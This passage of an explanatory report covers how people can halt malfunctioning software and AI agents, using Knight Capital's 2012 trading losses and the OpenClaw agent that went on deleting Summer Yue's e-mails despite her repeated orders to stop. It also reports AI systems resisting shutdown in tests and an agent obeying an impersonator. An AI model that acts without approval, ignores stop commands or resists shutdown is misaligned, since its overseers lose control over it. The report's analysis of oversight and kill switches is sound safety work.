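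In Tempe, an assessor could have found the late alert on paper by comparing the software's braking rules with T3. The camera recordings would have revealed the inattention. If an operator looks down 34 percent of the time, the chance that ten widely spaced, randomly chosen moments in the recordings all miss it is about 0.66<sup>10</sup>, or less than 2 percent. The 34 percent figure comes from the operator's final trip and may not have been typical of her earlier ones. A test with a dummy crossing away from a crosswalk might also have exposed the software's blind spot.

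Other facts are clear only in hindsight. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence in which the software would misclassify Herzberg, or that the operator would look down six seconds before impact. Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing could not have known which sensor would fail or how the pilots would divide their attention. But by the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the FAA knew that one bad sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly and that a trained crew had failed to diagnose it. They relied on the cutout procedure for more than four months while Boeing worked on new software.

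## Stopping trading software and AI agents

In August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital made almost 4,000 unwanted trades in 2.6 seconds, about the time an attentive operator in Tempe would have had to start braking. Harm from such software often builds up action by action instead of happening in a single crash, so the assessor has to estimate how much the software will do before somebody stops it.

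### Rate times response time

If the actions come at a steady rate, the sum is simple:

actions before the stop = action rate × response time

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as e-mail or a database. If an agent makes 5 wrong changes a second and someone stops it after 90 seconds, it will have made 450 wrong changes. A limit of 10 changes a minute would have reduced that to 15.

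The response time in this calculation starts at the first wrong action, so it includes any delay before the cue. If nothing reveals the problem for ten minutes and the person then takes 90 seconds to stop the agent, the unlimited agent will have made 3,450 changes and the limited one 115.

The calculation can also give a deadline for stopping the agent. Suppose the owner could repair up to 20 wrong changes by hand, and the cue appears with the first one. The unlimited agent makes 20 changes in 4 seconds, too fast for almost anyone to stop it in time. The limited agent takes 2 minutes. If a person needs 90 seconds to stop the agent, it can make at most about 13 changes a minute.

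The assessor should measure the rate in items affected rather than commands, because one command can delete a single message or a whole mailbox. The assessor also needs to know the largest single action the software can take, because a rate limit gives no protection if the first command erases the database.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order issued by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

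In the preceding days, Knight had put new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. The old code had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the code. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending new orders for each of them long after they were complete.

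The faulty orders ran for about 45 minutes and produced over 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's senior staff saw the positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the account that held them combined trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders then activated the old code on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

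Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to diagnose the fault first. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after two minutes would have limited the total to about $20 million, although the losses may not have grown evenly.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the disabled old code. If the first e-mail counts as the cue, Knight had 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30. An assessor should hesitate to count it, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

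The most important control Knight lacked was an automatic one. It had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The account where the positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already knew how to build such a control, since some strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they crossed a profit-and-loss limit.

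Stopping the router did not put Knight in a safe state either. The firm still held more than $6 billion in unwanted positions, and their value could change until it closed them.

### What trading rules require

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule of 2010. The rule requires a broker's systems to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be mistakes, such as duplicates or orders with an abnormal price or size. The broker must review these controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

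The American rule does not mention a kill switch, but the law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, took the case as a sign that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

European law is more explicit. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must disable itself and, like a latched emergency-stop button, stay off until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

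The same regulation requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the triggering event. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so the automatic limits matter more than the alert. The kill function cancels unfilled orders, but it would not have reversed any of Knight's completed trades.

### Summer Yue and the inbox

In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw began deleting e-mails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and not to act until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process.

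A screenshot shows Yue trying to intervene from a phone at 6:00 pm, when she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated the command in capitals. The agent kept running commands to clear out older messages. Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", in a post that drew nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that she ended the program on the Mac mini, which was hosting it.

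The times are given only to the minute, so the first and last messages were between two and four minutes apart. The full interval was longer, because Yue had probably seen something wrong before she wrote the first message and still had to reach the computer after the last. On the timeline used for other overrides, she had diagnosed the problem by 6:01 at the latest. Most of the known delay came after that, while she was using a control that did not work.

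The phone was within reach, but messages sent from it worked only if the agent read and followed them. The working control was at the computer. A stop button in the phone app that ended the program without going through the agent might have cut the response time to seconds.

It is unclear how much harm the agent did. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, it deleted hundreds of messages. One of the agent's commands had a note about moving messages to the trash. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover many of them.

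### What a stop has to reach

Ending the program was enough to stop an agent running on one computer. Agents that run on several companies' servers are harder to stop, because parts of their work can continue on other servers after one is shut down.

| What to stop | How | What may continue otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | End the program on the machine that hosts it | New actions |
| Credentials | Revoke its passwords and digital keys at each service | Actions by a restarted agent or a copy |
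| Queued tasks | Cancel scheduled jobs and unsent messages | Actions the agent requested before the stop |
| Copies | Find and end every other instance, including helpers the agent started | The same task on another machine |
| Other services | Suspend the orders, payments or automated workflows it set off | Effects that no longer depend on the agent |

Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model that generates its output, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and none is enough on its own. If the provider stops the model, for example, a service may still carry out instructions it has already received. Cutting the power can destroy the logs that investigators need.

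An AI agent's model can only request actions, and ordinary software has to carry them out. So the owner can stop that software or revoke its access, whatever the model outputs. Some AI systems have resisted being shut down in tests, which is another reason to keep the stop mechanism outside the agent's control.

Revoking credentials is often the best first step because it applies to every copy of the software that uses them, but it may not take effect immediately. Some services accept a temporary digital key until it expires, without checking whether the owner has revoked it. If a key remains valid for an hour after revocation, an agent making 10 changes a minute could make 600 more. The assessor should revoke a test agent's access and measure how long each service takes to refuse the agent.

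A stop can also leave work half finished. If an agent moves a file by deleting the original before saving the copy, an interruption between the two steps loses the file. The agent should save the copy first, so that the worst result is a duplicate. Designers need to find the points where an interruption would do damage before they can say that the halted system is safe.

The order to stop must also come from someone authorized to give it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator privileges because a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. A sensible arrangement would let many people pause an agent but require a verified identity to delete its data, change its permissions or restart it.

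### Approvals, limits, delays and automatic halts

Designers can also reduce the number of harmful actions that take effect before anyone stops the agent. The table compares four ways of doing this for the agent that makes 5 wrong changes a second, when a person stops it after 90 seconds. The last column shows how each safeguard would affect a legitimate job of 2,000 changes. The settings are invented.

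| Safeguard | Wrong changes that take effect | Cost to a legitimate job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | None; the job takes under 7 minutes |
| A person approves every change | 0 if the person refuses them all | 2 hours 47 minutes of attention, at 5 seconds each |
| Limit of 10 changes a minute | 15 | The job takes 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Every change waits 10 minutes | 0 if the stop cancels waiting changes | Each change arrives 10 minutes late |
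| Automatic halt after 20 changes | 20 | 100 halts |

Requiring a person's approval before an agent acts looks safest because nothing happens if the person does not respond, but the software around the agent has to enforce the rule. Yue's agent had an approval rule only as an instruction in the conversation, and the rule disappeared when the software shortened the conversation.

People may also approve by habit. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the term "trivial monitoring" for setups where a person can only let a system proceed or halt it. They argue that this passive role makes fatigue, overtrust and reluctance to halt the system especially likely. They also list late notification and too little time to react among other failures. They prefer setups where the person contributes judgement throughout the task, but acknowledge that this makes it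 harder to tell who is responsible for the result. They rely on a formal classification and earlier research, so the paper does not measure how often people approve without thinking.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. This may reflect habit, but it may also mean that most requests were harmless. If users refused requests at random, they would block only 7 in 100 harmful actions. A company could measure the share that users actually block by inserting test requests that they ought to refuse but that would do no damage if approved.

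Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work in response to a message), compared with 5 percent for new users. Many experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. But programmers checking their own code are a poor guide to how people oversee an agent that works while they are away, such as one that sorts their e-mail.

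Rate limits help people intervene whether they respond quickly or slowly, but they also delay useful work. A designer can apply the strictest limits only to actions that are hard to undo. For example, an agent might be allowed to label messages at any speed but delete no more than 10 a minute.

Perez recommends delaying when certain actions become irreversible. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, or an e-mail program could keep a message in the outbox. A person then has at least that long to intervene, however quickly the agent works. Someone still has to notice the problem in that time, and the delay must not cause harm, as it could with an urgent medical warning. Deletions need no delay if they can be undone. The agent must not be able to empty the trash or alter the backup, and the owner should test how long a restoration takes. Restoring 450 records may be quick if nobody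 has changed them since, but slow if colleagues have changed half of them.

An automatic halt does not depend on human reaction time, but a fixed count is a crude trigger. In the example, it would interrupt the legitimate job 100 times, and the owner would soon disable the halt or approve restarts without reviewing them. A better trigger compares the agent's actions with its task. For instance, it would halt an agent that is only allowed to make suggestions as soon as the agent tried to delete something. A comparable check at Knight would have detected that the router was sending out far more orders than it had received.

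A monitor may also be able to warn of harm before it happens. Perez cites *SafetyDrift*, a 2026 study in which a simple monitor detected about 95 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At 5 actions a second, 3.7 steps take about three-quarters of a second, which is long enough for an automatic halt but too short for a person to respond. At 10 actions a minute, they take 22 seconds, which might be enough for someone already watching with a stop button within reach. The monitor may miss more violations outside the study, so it should not be the only safeguard.

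Gaube and colleagues use the term "real-time oversight" for halting or changing individual outputs before they do harm. Nobody can do that for an agent making five changes a second. For most such agents, it is probably best to make actions recoverable and set automatic limits by default, and to require human approval only for the few actions that are both serious and irreversible. Keeping approvals few also matters because people are more likely to read the requests if they get three a day instead of three hundred.

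### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The provider must also explain the oversight measures in the instructions, and the organisation using the system assigns people to oversee it.

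As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU changed its rules again in July 2026, so providers need to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their type of system.

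The article sets no maximum time for the system to stop or for the person to respond. It also doesn't define a safe state or say how far away the control may be. A provider could therefore install a working stop button that takes two minutes to reach and argue that the system complies, even if the system can do its harm in ten seconds. The Act is more precise about reporting serious incidents, which providers must do within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days in the most widespread or disruptive cases.

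Another provision requires an organisation to suspend its use of a high-risk system "without undue delay" if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. As Perez points out, the organisation may lack the information to recognise the risk, and suspending its own use does not stop the system elsewhere. The Act does not let public authorities press the built-in stop, although they can have a system withdrawn or its use disabled.

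The Act's general wording is partly justified because no single time limit would suit both a medical device and a program that ranks job applications. But the Act could have required providers to calculate how much time people have to intervene and show that they can act within it, without setting the time itself. It also covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes a personal agent that tidies an inbox.

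### Forty instruments and 1,213 incidents

Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the AI Act, a Californian law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. Of these, only the AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law target the AI system while it is running. The Californian law applies when a business using an AI system under licence removes the system's ability to label AI-generated content. The provider must then revoke the licence within 96 hours.

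Perez found a binding stop requirement in seven of forty instruments, but that proportion depends partly on what was counted. Twelve of the forty are international agreements, technical standards or corporate commitments, most of which are not binding. Another thirteen are similar US state laws on companion chatbots. If those thirteen count as one, seven of sixteen national and regional instruments have a binding stop requirement. Perez also found that none of the instruments specifies the order in which to stop an agent's parts.

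For a second survey, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using the same written rules. They first screened out incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, which left 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it had been feasible. Perez settled some disagreements himself and the rest by rules fixed in advance.

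In 972 incidents, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, something did, but only 32 of these stops were technical cutoffs that worked in real time. Most of the rest were decisions by companies, agencies or courts. In 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it, like the riders who passed the escalator button. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the technology or the legal authority was missing.

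Perez classified 506 of those 632 as lacking legal authority and 126 as lacking technology. For agents, by contrast, 30 of 35 cases lacked the technology. These cases are few and include vehicles and robots as well as software, but they suggest that a new legal power would not be enough to stop many agents.

In 80 percent of incidents, the two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system, but they agreed on feasibility in only 60 percent. Their agreement on feasibility scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mainly for being difficult or serious, and changed the classification of five. The 80 percent figure seems fairly robust to these errors, since it was 83 percent among the 677 incidents that both models had classified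 identically. The split between law and technology is less reliable, partly because the rules assigned fake images and similar content spread through online platforms to the legal category.

The larger problem is that the database collects reported harms, so it may omit cases in which an operator stopped a system before anyone was hurt. Many of the harms it does include were over before anyone could intervene. For example, a fatal Tesla crash counts as an incident without a stop, although nobody could have halted the car once it had hit the lorry. The 80 percent figure is therefore not the failure rate of human overrides. The sample also lacks the OpenClaw case, in which the user eventually stopped the agent, because the database added it in June 2026, after Perez had taken the data.

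The survey also gives no response times, so it cannot show how many of the 340 cases left a person enough time to act. A database could help answer that if each report recorded when the cue appeared, when someone tried to intervene, when the system stopped, and how many actions the system took in between.
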